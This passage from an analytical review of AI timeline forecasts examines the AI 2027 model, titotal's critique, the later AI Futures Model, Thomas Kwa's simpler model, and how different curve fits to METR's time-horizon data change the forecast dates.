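| 15% shorter | 28 | 30 |
| 20% shorter | 22 | 22.5 |

Changing the cut from 5% to 20% moves the date by 29 months. The published model did produce some of this spread by other means, since varying T₀ from 2.5 to 9 months with α fixed at 0.1 moves the date from about 21 months to 74. The lack of a range for the starting horizon matters less, because an error of a factor of two in METR's figure would move the exponential date by 4.5 months and the superexponential date by less than one month.

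The fixed cut also reduces the effect of the required horizon, the input with by far the widest range. Going from one month to 1,200 years, the two ends of Lifland's interval, takes 62 months on the exponential curve but only 13 on the superexponential one. This 14,400-fold range adds only about a year of spread to the superexponential runs, much less than a reader would expect from the table of inputs alone.

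To show how little the starting point matters, titotal imagined a starting horizon of one nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years. Superhuman coding would still arrive before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had tried something similar in the actual simulation, replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. With Lifland's central inputs, making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter in this way delays the exponential date by 13 years, but the superexponential date by only eight months.

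This happens because the equation counts the cuts in doubling time from the start of the simulation, whatever the starting horizon. A system that began at 15 nanoseconds would need 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. Its next doubling would then take three days, compared with 4.5 months for a system that began at 15 minutes. Lifland answered that the weight on the superexponential curve should depend on the starting horizon, and that anyone who lowers the horizon a lot should lower the weight too. His reply is fair if the nanosecond test is treated as a prediction, since nobody would use those inputs. But he also concedes that two of the model's inputs depend on each other in a way the equations left out.

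### Research speed-ups and a bug

All the waits above are in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The model then shortens them, because it assumes that AI will speed up AI research well before the superhuman coder arrives. In the time-horizon method, algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 times its 2024 pace and rises to 8.5 times in Lifland's central estimate. Algorithms account for half of all progress. Compute accounts for the other half and gets no speed-up. (The April model fixed this split too.)

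The speed-up applies to all three curves, so even the "exponential" branch grows superexponentially in calendar time. In the code, with Lifland's central inputs and without the smaller adjustments, the speed-up shortens the exponential wait from 73 months to about 38 and the superexponential wait from 37 months to about 19. titotal reports that Lifland's median in the second method would have been four years later without the speed-ups.

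titotal tested the speed-up equation by running it backwards, which the forecasters had not done. According to the equation, AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. For the equation to agree with him, the final speed-up would have to be about 1.17-fold, which is almost none.

Much of the contradiction came from a programming error. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to let only the part of the speed-up above 1 grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, that gives

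1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^½ = 1.87

The code let the whole multiplier grow, which gives

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^½ = 3.06

For past dates, the intended formula levels off at 1 because the excess over 1 shrinks towards zero. The coded formula instead falls below 1, which makes earlier research look far too slow, and it makes future research too fast. With the intended formula, the 73-month wait would shrink to about 48 months instead of 38. That 10-month difference roughly agrees with the forecasters' own figure of nine months for the bug's effect on the median. No range on any input would have covered the error, because every simulated run contained it.

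### The benchmark fit that the code leaves out

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 at the time, and they put the best humans at 1.5. The fit predicted that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026.

titotal searched the code and found no trace of the fit. Instead, each forecaster had typed in a range of dates by judgement, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The fit's own 80% interval ran from early 2026 to early 2027. titotal first called the write-up false on this point and then withdrew the word, because one of its tables does list the typed-in ranges. The remaining complaint was that readers would assume the fit fed into the simulation. Lifland said that it had informed the estimates, and defended adjusting a fit by judgement.

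The fit also assumed a highest possible score. The forecasters set this ceiling at 2.0, tried values 0.25 higher and lower, and reported that the date moved by only about half a year. titotal pointed out that all of these ceilings are above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. Lifland reasonably replied to this last result that the ceiling can't be below 1.0, because reference solutions to the tasks score 1.0. But the sensitivity test had covered only ceilings that made little difference, and the forecasters later added the words "within this range" to their claim.

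The time-horizon step had a similar problem. Lifland and Jurkovic lowered the doubling time at the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench to a median of about 3 months, partly because superexponential growth would have shortened it by then. They also used this lower value in the exponential and subexponential runs, so those runs included some of the acceleration they were supposed to rule out, and the three curves differed less than their names imply.

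*Comments on AI 2027* also objects to the list of gaps, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A respondent there accepts the warning but says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding. The model does include time for unlisted gaps, and the forecasters disagreed widely about how much. Jurkovic allowed 3 months, Lifland 5.5 and the FutureSearch forecasters 14.7. This allowance turns uncertainty about the model's structure into a parameter, and past data offer little help in choosing its value.

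### The May 2025 revision

Lifland revised both methods in May 2025, mostly in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic list how far each change moved the median, based on 5,000 simulations per change. The effects are accurate to within a month or two and do not add up exactly.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
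| Superexponential growth can begin partway through | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| A range for software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Raising that share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of growth in the research workforce | no change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of compute growth | no change | 2 months later |
| A range for the 10% cut | 1 month later | 1 month later |

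The first two rows change the equations, and in the time-horizon method they moved the median much more than all the other rows combined. Adding a range for α, which titotal had called one of the most influential numbers in the model, moved the median by one month. α could still be important, because a range around 10% includes both faster and slower curves. Their effects on the median largely offset each other, so the change would appear mainly in the width of the distribution.

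Overall, the time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the upper end of its 80% interval moved from 2039 to 2052. The benchmarks-and-gaps model's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

titotal welcomed the range on α but thought most of the objections still applied, and found the new treatment of superexponential growth odd. A quarter of the runs were superexponential from the start and 10% were subexponential. The rest began as exponential and switched at a horizon drawn at random, so about 90% would eventually become superexponential. titotal saw no reason for a delayed switch, which could no longer draw support from the recent speed-up in METR's data. Lifland's reason was that the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons. He expected the step from 100 years to 1,000 to be much easier than the step from one day to ten. The delay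 does at least tie the change in growth to a level of ability, which the April equation had failed to do.

### The authors' reply

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo answered titotal briefly in June 2025 and at length that December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and conceded several points:

- The speed-up code contained the bug described above, and they should have looked harder at individual runs and at what the model implied about the past.
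- They had joined the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts of the second method badly.
- One of their arguments for superexponential growth was wrong. They had suggested that companies now release systems sooner after training, but this would make recent progress look faster than it was.
- A graph that they had publicised as the AI 2027 prediction did not come from the model. Its caption gave a cut of 15% per doubling, where the model used 10%. (In the table above, that difference is worth nine months.)

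Correcting everything that titotal and Johnson found, along with a few smaller problems, moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo called the change substantial but normal for a young field, and rejected titotal's description of the model as "bad". They agreed with titotal that many different curves can fit the data, a problem discussed in a later section.

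The forecasters still defended the superexponential curve, and Lifland now thought that giving it 45% had been too little. The write-up had offered two main reasons for the curve, the faster doubling since 2024 and an intuition that long tasks resemble each other. Based on that intuition, the forecasters had guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step is about six doublings, so if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the second step takes roughly half as long as the first. titotal accepted the arithmetic but doubted the premise, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks. The recent speed-up could also be a one-off gain from new training methods.

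The December reply argued instead that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and that the horizon can only become infinite with a finite amount of effective compute if it grows superexponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned this argument in a footnote in April but doubted it, because METR grades systems on their absolute success rate. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for an AI that beats every human.

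If one accepts the definition, the argument shows that growth must become superexponential at some point, but it doesn't show when, and it gives no reason for a constant 10% cut. Growth could be exponential up to a ten-year horizon and superexponential after that, in which case the superhuman coder would arrive on the date that exponential growth predicts. The argument is therefore a better reason for including the curve than for choosing these particular numbers.

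titotal raised a related difficulty in the discussion that followed. With the central inputs, the horizon goes from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Companies cannot add much compute, data or staff in five weeks, and the model counts the help from AI researchers separately. Lifland's reasoning was that very long tasks all depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that masters them for one length has nearly mastered them for the next. That may be true, but no data existed at such horizons to test it.

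### Is a "least bad" model worth publishing?

titotal's harshest conclusion was about how people used the forecast. Models should have a strong theoretical basis or fit existing data before anyone makes life decisions with them, and titotal thought this one had neither. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in June that it was still the "least bad" timelines model available and challenged others to do better. In the AI Futures Project's December reply, they argued that the alternative is intuition and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, has to assume something about how soon AI will change the profession, even if they never put a number on it. They also saw publication as a way to explain their reasoning and to let critics improve it.

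One reader answered that a bad formal model can be worse than none, citing two cases from economics where, the reader argued, a formal model did harm that a plain argument might not have done. Paul Samuelson repeatedly forecast that Soviet output would overtake American output, and the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* helped governments justify austerity until others found a spreadsheet error in it. Another reader, commenting on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, wrote that some hedging against unknown unknowns is wise, but that a probabilistic model still narrows the possibilities and is better than no model.

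Publishing the model clearly helped the forecasters and their critics. Because the code was public, titotal could find a nine-month error that no one could have found in an intuitive forecast. Zvi praised the exchange for this reason in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, and noted that Kokotajlo had since moved his median to 2028. Zvi attributes the move to events since publication, while Lifland attributed much of it to the model. In December, the group replaced the model with one that, according to the AI Futures Project, predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did.

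The economic examples apply better to the wider audience. AI 2027 drew almost a million visitors to the group's website within weeks, and few of them could have known that the benchmark fit was missing from the code or that the 10% was a guess. The write-up had no disclaimer about its heavy reliance on intuitive judgement until December 2025. An earlier, more prominent disclaimer would have answered much of the reader's objection, and the model could still have been public.

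The corrections only partly support titotal's claim that even these distributions severely understate the uncertainty. The original 80% interval for Lifland's time-horizon method ran from October 2025 to 2039. Correcting the mistakes found in the first eight months moved the median to November 2029, which is still well inside that interval, though the critics corrected the chosen structure and hardly tested alternatives such as a plateau. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027, on which the scenario's plausibility depended, was less robust and fell by almost half.

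## How did the AI Futures Model of 2025 and 2026 treat the same choices?

The AI Futures Model replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025. It turns several choices that critics had disputed into inputs with ranges, and anyone can change these inputs on its website. The model has 33 parameters, by Thomas Kwa's count. The AI Futures Project bases some of their values on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo therefore each run the model with their own settings.

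### Three stages

In the first stage, AI takes over more of the coding until the automated coder arrives. In the second, it improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people. The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself. In some runs it reaches superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion dies down and further progress requires more compute.

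The same equations apply throughout. Kwa discussed them with the forecasters and summarised them in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong version of the announcement. They form a loop around effective compute *E*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency *S*:

1. As *E* grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve.
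2. People and AI divide the tasks between them, and slow tasks hold back the rest. If AI did half of the tasks at unlimited speed, total coding labour would grow 2.8-fold.
3. The model takes the square root of this labour, because adding coders who work in parallel brings diminishing returns. The 2.8-fold gain becomes 1.7-fold.
4. Coding labour combines with the compute available for experiments, and a shortage of either slows the experiments down.
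5. Multiplying the rate of experiments by research taste gives research effort, *R*.
6. Research effort raises software efficiency, which raises *E*, and the loop starts again.

The last step follows the equation

d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *S*^(1 − β)

If β is zero, constant effort makes software improve at a constant percentage rate. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find, and researchers need 2^β times as much effort to keep up the same rate each time *S* doubles.

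β also helps determine whether the intelligence explosion can sustain itself. Suppose compute and coding labour stay constant, and each doubling of effective compute brings *m* doublings of research taste. *R* then grows as *S*^*m*, so the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to *S*^(*m* − β). Growth accelerates if *m* is larger than β. Each doubling of research speed takes

*b* = 2^(β/*m* − 1)

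times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median values, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*, *b* is about 1.2, so taste alone would not sustain an explosion. But *b* falls below 1 in 38% of his simulations. The takeoff model published with AI 2027 had a median *b* of about 0.7, which made each doubling faster than the last.

### Choices that became parameters

The new model uses time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The forecasters convert the past trend of horizon against date into one of horizon against effective compute. They extend this trend until it reaches the horizon they consider sufficient, and set coding automation to 100% at that point. One of them told Kwa that other methods, such as Cotra's anchors, could estimate the same quantity, and that they would have liked to use more than one method but ran out of time.

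The shape of the extended trend depends on the "doubling difficulty growth factor" (*d*). Each doubling of the horizon takes *d* times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. If effective compute grows at a constant exponential rate, the horizon grows exponentially when *d* is 1 and superexponentially when *d* is lower. A *d* of 0.9 is then equivalent to the 10% cut in AI 2027.

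| Choice | AI 2027 model, April 2025 | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of horizon growth | Three curves with fixed weights | One factor, *d*, with a range |
| Returns to software research | No diminishing returns | Diminishing, at a rate set by β |
| Compute for experiments | Left out | Combines with coding labour |
| Speed-up of research before full automation | A curve drawn between two estimates | Calculated from the share of tasks automated |

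A Monte Carlo run draws values for inputs such as the current doubling time, the horizon an automated coder needs, and *d*. Some draws are correlated. When coding ability improves quickly in a run, taste tends to as well, so an early automated coder is often followed by a fast intelligence explosion.

These changes mattered more than the new data. With Lifland's settings, the new median for the superhuman coder is five years later than in the old time-horizon method, and the new model gives a 9% chance of arrival before the old median. The group also compared single runs of the two models at median settings and found a similar five-year gap. It attributes about two years of that gap to a smaller effect from early automation, and about one year each to including experiment compute, updated parameters, and slower growth in compute and staff.

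The new model still has a fixed structure. In it, for instance, a company always splits its compute between training, experiments and automated coders in the same proportions, and data improves in step with algorithms. AI in the model also does not speed up the design or manufacture of chips, and its effects on the economy do not feed back into research.

The model also assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute, whereas METR's simpler extrapolation uses calendar time. The two approaches agree while compute grows at its usual pace and diverge when it slows. A commenter on the LessWrong version preferred calendar time because Moore's law had followed it closely. Another cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted falling costs only slightly better than time did. The record therefore gives little help in choosing between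 compute and calendar time.

### How much the doubling factor matters

The date of the automated coder is most sensitive to the current doubling time, the required horizon and *d*. The table shows how far the date moved in the forecasters' own experiments. The last two rows start from the website's default settings, which include Lifland's required horizon of 125 years.

| Settings | Automated coder |
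|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's, with *d* raised to 1 | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo's, with *d* at 1 and a doubling time of about 4 months | 2030 |
| Default, with *d* raised to 0.99 | January 2040 |
| Default, with a doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 |

The last two changes have nearly the same effect, but one is much easier to believe than the other. A doubling time of 9.5 months is slower than the seven-month trend since 2019, whereas a *d* of 0.99 is almost the plain exponential that METR itself extrapolates. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its time-horizon work, METR estimates that *d* can move the date from 2028 to 2050, and adds that there is "little data" on it. (The full range is wider still, because users can set *d* above 1 and push the date back as far as they like.)

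The slowdown in compute growth explains part of this sensitivity. If the horizon starts at 30 minutes, it must double 19 times to reach 125 working years. With an initial doubling time of 5.5 months (Lifland's median), *d* at 0.99 and steady growth in effective compute, that would take about eight years, until late 2033. The model gives 2040, presumably because compute and staff grow more slowly in the 2030s. A change that delays the automated coder pushes more of the work into those slower years, which delays it further.

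Time horizon measurements are too noisy to settle the value of *d*. In the time an exponential trend takes to double five times, a trend with *d* = 0.9 doubles 6.6 times. That difference of 1.6 doublings is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or 3.5 doublings. Kokotajlo also feared that METR would stop measuring by 2027 because long tasks cost so much to build and test. In that case, nobody could tell whether the horizon was growing faster than exponentially or still exponentially.

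Theory does not settle whether growth is superexponential either. When a physicist called superexponential growth "unphysical" in a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site, the reply included a toy model in which people and AI both make progress at a constant rate. Suppose the AI starts one unit ahead but gains only *a* units an hour, while the human gains one. The human catches up after 1/(1 − *a*) hours, which is 2 hours when *a* is 0.5, 10 hours when it is 0.9, and never when it reaches 1. An AI whose rate keeps improving can therefore reach an infinite horizon while that rate is still finite. The physicist objected that extra time brings shrinking returns for people and machines alike, and that an engineer's whole career contains perhaps ten years of actual coding, so an AI could be superhuman at a finite horizon.

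Even if the toy model is right, it allows very different values of *d*. If *a* rises by the same amount each year, each doubling of the horizon takes half as long as the one before, so *d* is 0.5. If the remaining gap, 1 − *a*, shrinks by the same percentage each year, *d* is 1 and the horizon never becomes infinite.

Another commenter on the LessWrong version questioned whether *d* should affect the date so strongly. The argument for an infinite horizon is about how ability translates into METR's measure, and is no reason to think that AI will become able to do a programmer's job with less compute. One of the forecasters replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence of an automated coder. That is reasonable, but the required horizon then has to change along with *d*, because the same number of years represents a different level of ability on each curve. Kokotajlo made this point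 about his own exponential run and doubted that he should have kept the requirement fixed. Some of the 22-year range that METR reports may come from changing *d* without changing the required horizon.

### What the forecasters changed by hand

Lifland adjusted the model's output to reach his final percentiles of 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085. This delayed the median by less than two years but the 90th percentile by 23 years, so a large part of the late tail comes from his judgement. He had made a similar correction to the AI 2027 model, from December 2028 to 2030, and was later glad he had. This time he wanted a weaker correction for undiscovered mistakes because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

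Kokotajlo had reasons to move in both directions. Caution favoured later dates, while his intuition and some private information favoured earlier ones. In the version on the group's own site he keeps the model's median of 2029, and in the LessWrong version he moves it back a year. Both versions widen the distribution at each end, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. If both figures roughly describe the automated coder, his 10th percentile is in early 2027 and his 90th is before 2050. (These are the December figures, from before the spring revision.)

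Lifland adjusted the time from automated coder to superintelligence in the other direction. He raised the chance that it takes less than three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He thought accounting for unknown mistakes would probably lengthen this stage too, but he found the reasons to expect a shorter one stronger. His adjustments partly cancel in the date of superintelligence, because the automated coder arrives later but the stage after it is shorter.

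One reader put the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence at more than 100 years for both forecasters. Based on his figures for earlier milestones, Lifland's 10th percentile for superintelligence can't be earlier than mid-2027, so a gap that large requires at least a 10% chance that superintelligence has not arrived by 2127. This is possible, because he gave a 10% chance of no automated coder by 2085 and some of his runs have a slow third stage.

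The reader's figure is harder to reconcile with Kokotajlo's view. He gave a 94% chance of AGI by 2050, so he would also have to give at least a 4% chance that AGI arrives by then and superintelligence takes more than 75 years longer. His median for the last step, from automated coder to superintelligence, was about a year and a half. He also suspected that this step would be extremely fast if the automated coder came late, because so much compute would have accumulated. The reader's figure may describe the model's output before adjustment, in which a late automated coder tends to go with a slow last step, and this correlation widens the distribution of dates for superintelligence.

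Even without that century, Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder is so wide that his distribution as a whole is hard to call too narrow. But little of that width lies before the median, so the long tail would not correct for a route to much faster progress that he had left out. The late end also depends on equations that the forecasters don't trust so far ahead. They run simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but say they "wouldn't dream of confidently extrapolating" the horizon trend for thirty years, and the raw 90th percentile of 2062 is further away than that.

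### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa built his model, which METR published in February 2026, in about 15 hours. He based it on the AI Futures Model but reduced it to two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = σ(*v* × (ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*₅₀))

*L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and *E*₅₀ is the effective compute at which *f* reaches one half. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so labour on each of those tasks grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). This factor is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. The AI Futures Model allows easier substitution between tasks, so the corresponding factors would be 2.8 and 1,000 if AI did its share at unlimited speed.

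| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could do in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that raises *f* from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ, the combined returns to labour and compute | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum | 12% to 35% |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |

A short calculation gives a date close to the published median. If starting automation and *v* are in the middle of their ranges, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold before AI can do 99% of the tasks. At the initial rate of 13-fold a year, this takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. Kwa gives the median as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. Varying *v* across its full range in this calculation gives dates from 2029 to 2034.

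In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, *v* and β delay the date most, and the split between labour and compute hardly matters because both grow quickly. A high β of 0.9 gives a date of 2034. The median is later than 2036 only if raising automation from 50% to 73% requires more than about 37 times as much effective compute.

Kwa leaves out research taste and effects on the wider economy, so his model does not cover the intelligence explosion. Most of his simplifications make progress slower, but his Cobb-Douglas rule for combining labour and compute makes it faster. Lifland told him the group had avoided this rule because it allows infinite progress from infinite compute with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa thought this was less absurd than it sounds. He also pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the years that matter, so the rule makes little difference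 to the dates.

They disagreed mainly about evidence. Kwa thinks that uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up developers' work, would narrow the range of dates much more than time horizon does. In a later exchange, he used uplift to argue against an automated coder arriving as late as 2049. He supposed that AI could do about 37.5% of the tasks at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier. If automation continued along the same curve, it would reach 95% before about 2045. One of the AI Futures forecasters replied that there was too little evidence about current uplift, or about the shape of the curve, to support this. The forecaster also thought that Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than his model's output, and said his remaining doubt was whether future tasks would be as easy to automate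 as the early ones.

### What agreement between the two can show

With Kokotajlo's settings, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher, the milestone closest to Kwa's, is 2030, about two years before Kwa's median. Kwa left out time horizon and research taste, so the rough agreement suggests that the median doesn't depend heavily on either. Kwa likewise concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

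But the two models share too much for their agreement to count as independent confirmation. Both model automation as a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute, and both use the same growth law for software efficiency. Kwa took his parameter values partly from other timeline models, and his compute path after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model.

Suppose the error in each model's date has a standard deviation of five years. If the errors are independent, averaging the two dates reduces the standard deviation to 3.5 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 4.7 years, and the two dates typically differ by only about three years. A two-year gap would then be unsurprising even if both dates were badly wrong.

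The two models disagree far more about late dates. Most of Kwa's runs reach 99% automation by the mid-2030s, whereas Lifland's raw 90th percentile for automating coding alone is 2062. Kwa removed *d*, the input that can delay the larger model most, and the late dates largely disappeared. The comparison therefore doesn't fully support his claim that any reasonable model gives superhuman AI researchers before 2036, barring a wall or a deliberate slowdown. With near-exponential horizon growth, the AI Futures Model gives 2040 for the automated coder alone. To defend the claim, one would have to call that setting unreasonable or count its slowdown in compute as a wall.

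A check that shares fewer equations with the models would be more informative. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which it put at about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, until it reaches $100 trillion. This gives a date around the end of 2031, close to both models' forecasts, without using time horizon or an automation curve. The method assumes that revenue grows at the same rate throughout a 5,000-fold increase, and the group notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

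## How far apart are forecasts from curves that fit the same data?

METR's time-horizon series is useful for measuring how much the choice of curve matters. Several recent timeline models rely on it, and METR publishes the underlying data, so critics have fitted many curves to it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which METR first released in March 2025, started the series.

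### The exponential fit

The paper uses 170 tasks, ranging from one-second decisions, such as which file probably contains a password, to software projects that take a person up to 30 hours. Skilled people made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and each AI system attempted each task about eight times. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025, an increase of almost 12 doublings.

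They then plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fitted a straight line, which represents exponential growth. Its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm. A linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity, both fitted poorly.

Kwa and colleagues also considered more complex curves but decided against them. They had only 12 frontier models, and two parameters already fit those closely, so they expected extra parameters to fit noise. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. The data could not determine where a logistic curve would level off because growth had not yet slowed. Random-growth models, such as one David Roodman applied to economic history, often give very wide intervals.

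That is a good reason to distrust forecasts from a more complex curve, but it is not evidence that growth will stay exponential. The horizons cover a 3,300-fold range, so any curve that rises fairly steadily through them on a logarithmic scale will explain most of the variation.

If the trend continues, AI reaches a horizon of one month (167 working hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Kwa and colleagues say their interval leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, which they consider responsible for most of their uncertainty.

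### The choice of window

Even a modeller who is sure that growth is exponential must choose which years to fit. The table shows four doubling times for METR's series. The last two columns extrapolate each from the 12-hour horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, counting 2,000 working hours in a year. The 125-year horizon is Lifland's requirement for an automated coder.

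| Data | Doubling time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, all tasks | 207 days | spring 2028 | spring 2034 |
| 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks | 172 days | late 2027 | late 2032 |
| 2024 models only | 143 days | summer 2027 | autumn 2031 |
| Since 2024, in METR's January 2026 table | 89 days | early 2027 | summer 2029 |

The choice of window alone moves the 125-year date by almost five years. The 95% interval for the full series, 166 to 240 days, excludes both of the shorter doubling times because it comes from a fit with a single doubling time for all the years. A modeller who sampled from that interval would therefore never draw the recent pace.

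Kwa and colleagues had noticed the change of pace. o3 lay further above their long-run line than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006), but they had little confidence in the faster trend because only seven frontier models supported it. They suggested that developers had begun training models to take many actions in a row and rewarding them for the result. Such training could keep improving, which would make the faster pace permanent, or it could be a one-time gain. Choosing which period to fit means assuming one of these outcomes, so it is a structural choice even though it looks like a choice of data.

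### Two fits and six stories

In the June 2025 critique of AI 2027, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's time-horizon series, each with three parameters. The first was the AI 2027 curve without its research speed-ups. Its best fit had a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4% shorter, which makes the horizon infinite after 4.6 years. The second, which titotal called "quadexp", also accelerates but never becomes infinite. The two curves are almost indistinguishable on past data, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

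titotal explains why each of the six curves from the first section might be right. The table shows when each curve reaches the two horizons that the AI 2027 forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Curve | Jurkovic's requirement (1.5 months) | Lifland's requirement (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
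| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

Lifland's requirement is about 80 times Jurkovic's, but on most of the curves, using it instead of Jurkovic's adds less time to the forecast than changing the curve does, and on the first curve it adds almost none.

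The six curves are weaker evidence than the two fits. titotal endorsed none of them, did not consider them equally likely, and said they fit only if one accepts arguments for ignoring some of the data. The first curve, for example, misses the earliest models, which titotal imagines a supporter dismissing as too weak to count. The differences among the six therefore reflect uncertainty about which period of data to fit as well as about the shape of growth. The two fits use the same data points and still disagree completely within five years.

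titotal took this as support for METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential. With 11 data points, even a third parameter can change the forecast drastically. But the same argument also applies to the exponential, which is the quadexp curve with its acceleration set to zero. Leaving out a parameter that the data can't pin down is equivalent to fixing its value in advance.

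### Four shapes in one statistical model

titotal compared the curves by eye. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared them statistically, using an item response model. Schools and testing companies use such models to mark exams. The model looks at which students answered which questions correctly, and estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions.

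METR's method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In Moss's model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but individual tasks can be easier or harder than their length suggests. Ability then follows one of four curves over time:

- a straight line, which gives exponential growth in the horizon
- a quadratic, which gives superexponential growth
- a power law, which can bend either way
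- a saturating curve, which has a ceiling.

All four curves fitted METR's newer data about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most 6 points, which Moss considered too little to choose between them. Their forecasts for the 50% time horizon were much further apart.

| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon: mean (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean (95% interval) |
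|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

For the 125-year horizon, the means for the straight line and the quadratic are 31 months apart. The straight line's whole 95% interval is only 28 months wide, so a reader who saw that interval alone would underestimate the spread even among shapes that keep rising. The disagreement also grows with distance, since the same two means are only ten months apart for the one-month horizon. (The next section works out what happens to the spread when one pools these distributions.)

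Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite on some date. Fitting the curve hardly changed his prior, the distribution he chose for that date before seeing any data, so the data contain almost no information about whether or when such a date will come. They do provide some evidence against subexponential growth, at least among power laws, because the power law he fitted could bend either way and bent upwards.

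A METR researcher replied that Moss had used only the newer data, though METR also had results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best, and that the other curves would fit the early years badly.
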